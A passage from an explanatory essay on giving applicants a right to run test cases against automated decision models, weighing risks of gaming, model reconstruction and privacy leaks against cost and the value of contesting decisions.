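An organisation might worry that applicants would use the tests to learn how to fool the model. Stewart replies that 50 tests are too few to map a model with many features. Stewart also cites housing in the United States, where testers have submitted paired applications since 1968 to detect discrimination without causing widespread gaming. But those testers are looking for unlawful treatment. Knowing which features a lender scores might help an unreliable borrower look reliable, whereas knowing that a landlord discriminates by race doesn't help an unreliable tenant do so.

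The limit of 50 tests also protects complicated models much better than simple ones. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for 20 yes-or-no features. An applicant could test her own application and then change one feature at a time, and after 21 tests she would know what every feature was worth. In the invented app store, eight tests would cover every possible app. An organisation could protect a simple model better by revealing only the decision for each test, not the score. Applicants could still see whether a corrected record reverses a rejection, but they could no longer appeal because of a change in ranking.

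For fraud detection and similar systems, Stewart would let only licensed representatives, regulators or other trusted parties run the tests. Much of an app store's screening probably belongs in this group because of spammers. A representative could check whether the developer's corrected record would change the decision, and still not tell her how many points each feature adds.

Huang and Grote also warn that people could use test results to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. Preventing this requires limiting the number of tests, but an applicant who can run more tests is more likely to find the evidence she needs. Huang and Grote add that privileged people tend to be better placed to game a system, so wider access could increase inequality.

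The organisation could also cheat by making the model behave better in tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties to prevent this.

The cost is hard to predict. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because only about 4% of Americans who use credit dispute something in their credit report each year. Handling each dispute costs $5 to $10. But most people who use credit haven't been rejected recently, and those who have would probably ask for tests more often. Case workers would cost much more than an automated test, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

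Some critics object that rights like these demand more openness from models than people expect from human decision-makers. Stewart replies that a lawyer can question a loan officer under oath but not a model, so the applicant needs some other way to examine it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision means little without access to this kind of evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

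The organisation could start by showing each applicant her recorded values and rerunning the model whenever she proves one wrong. This would cost little and reveal almost nothing about the model. The objections about gaming and secrecy apply mainly to letting applicants test the model more freely, which is easier to justify for a mortgage or a job than for a small app update.
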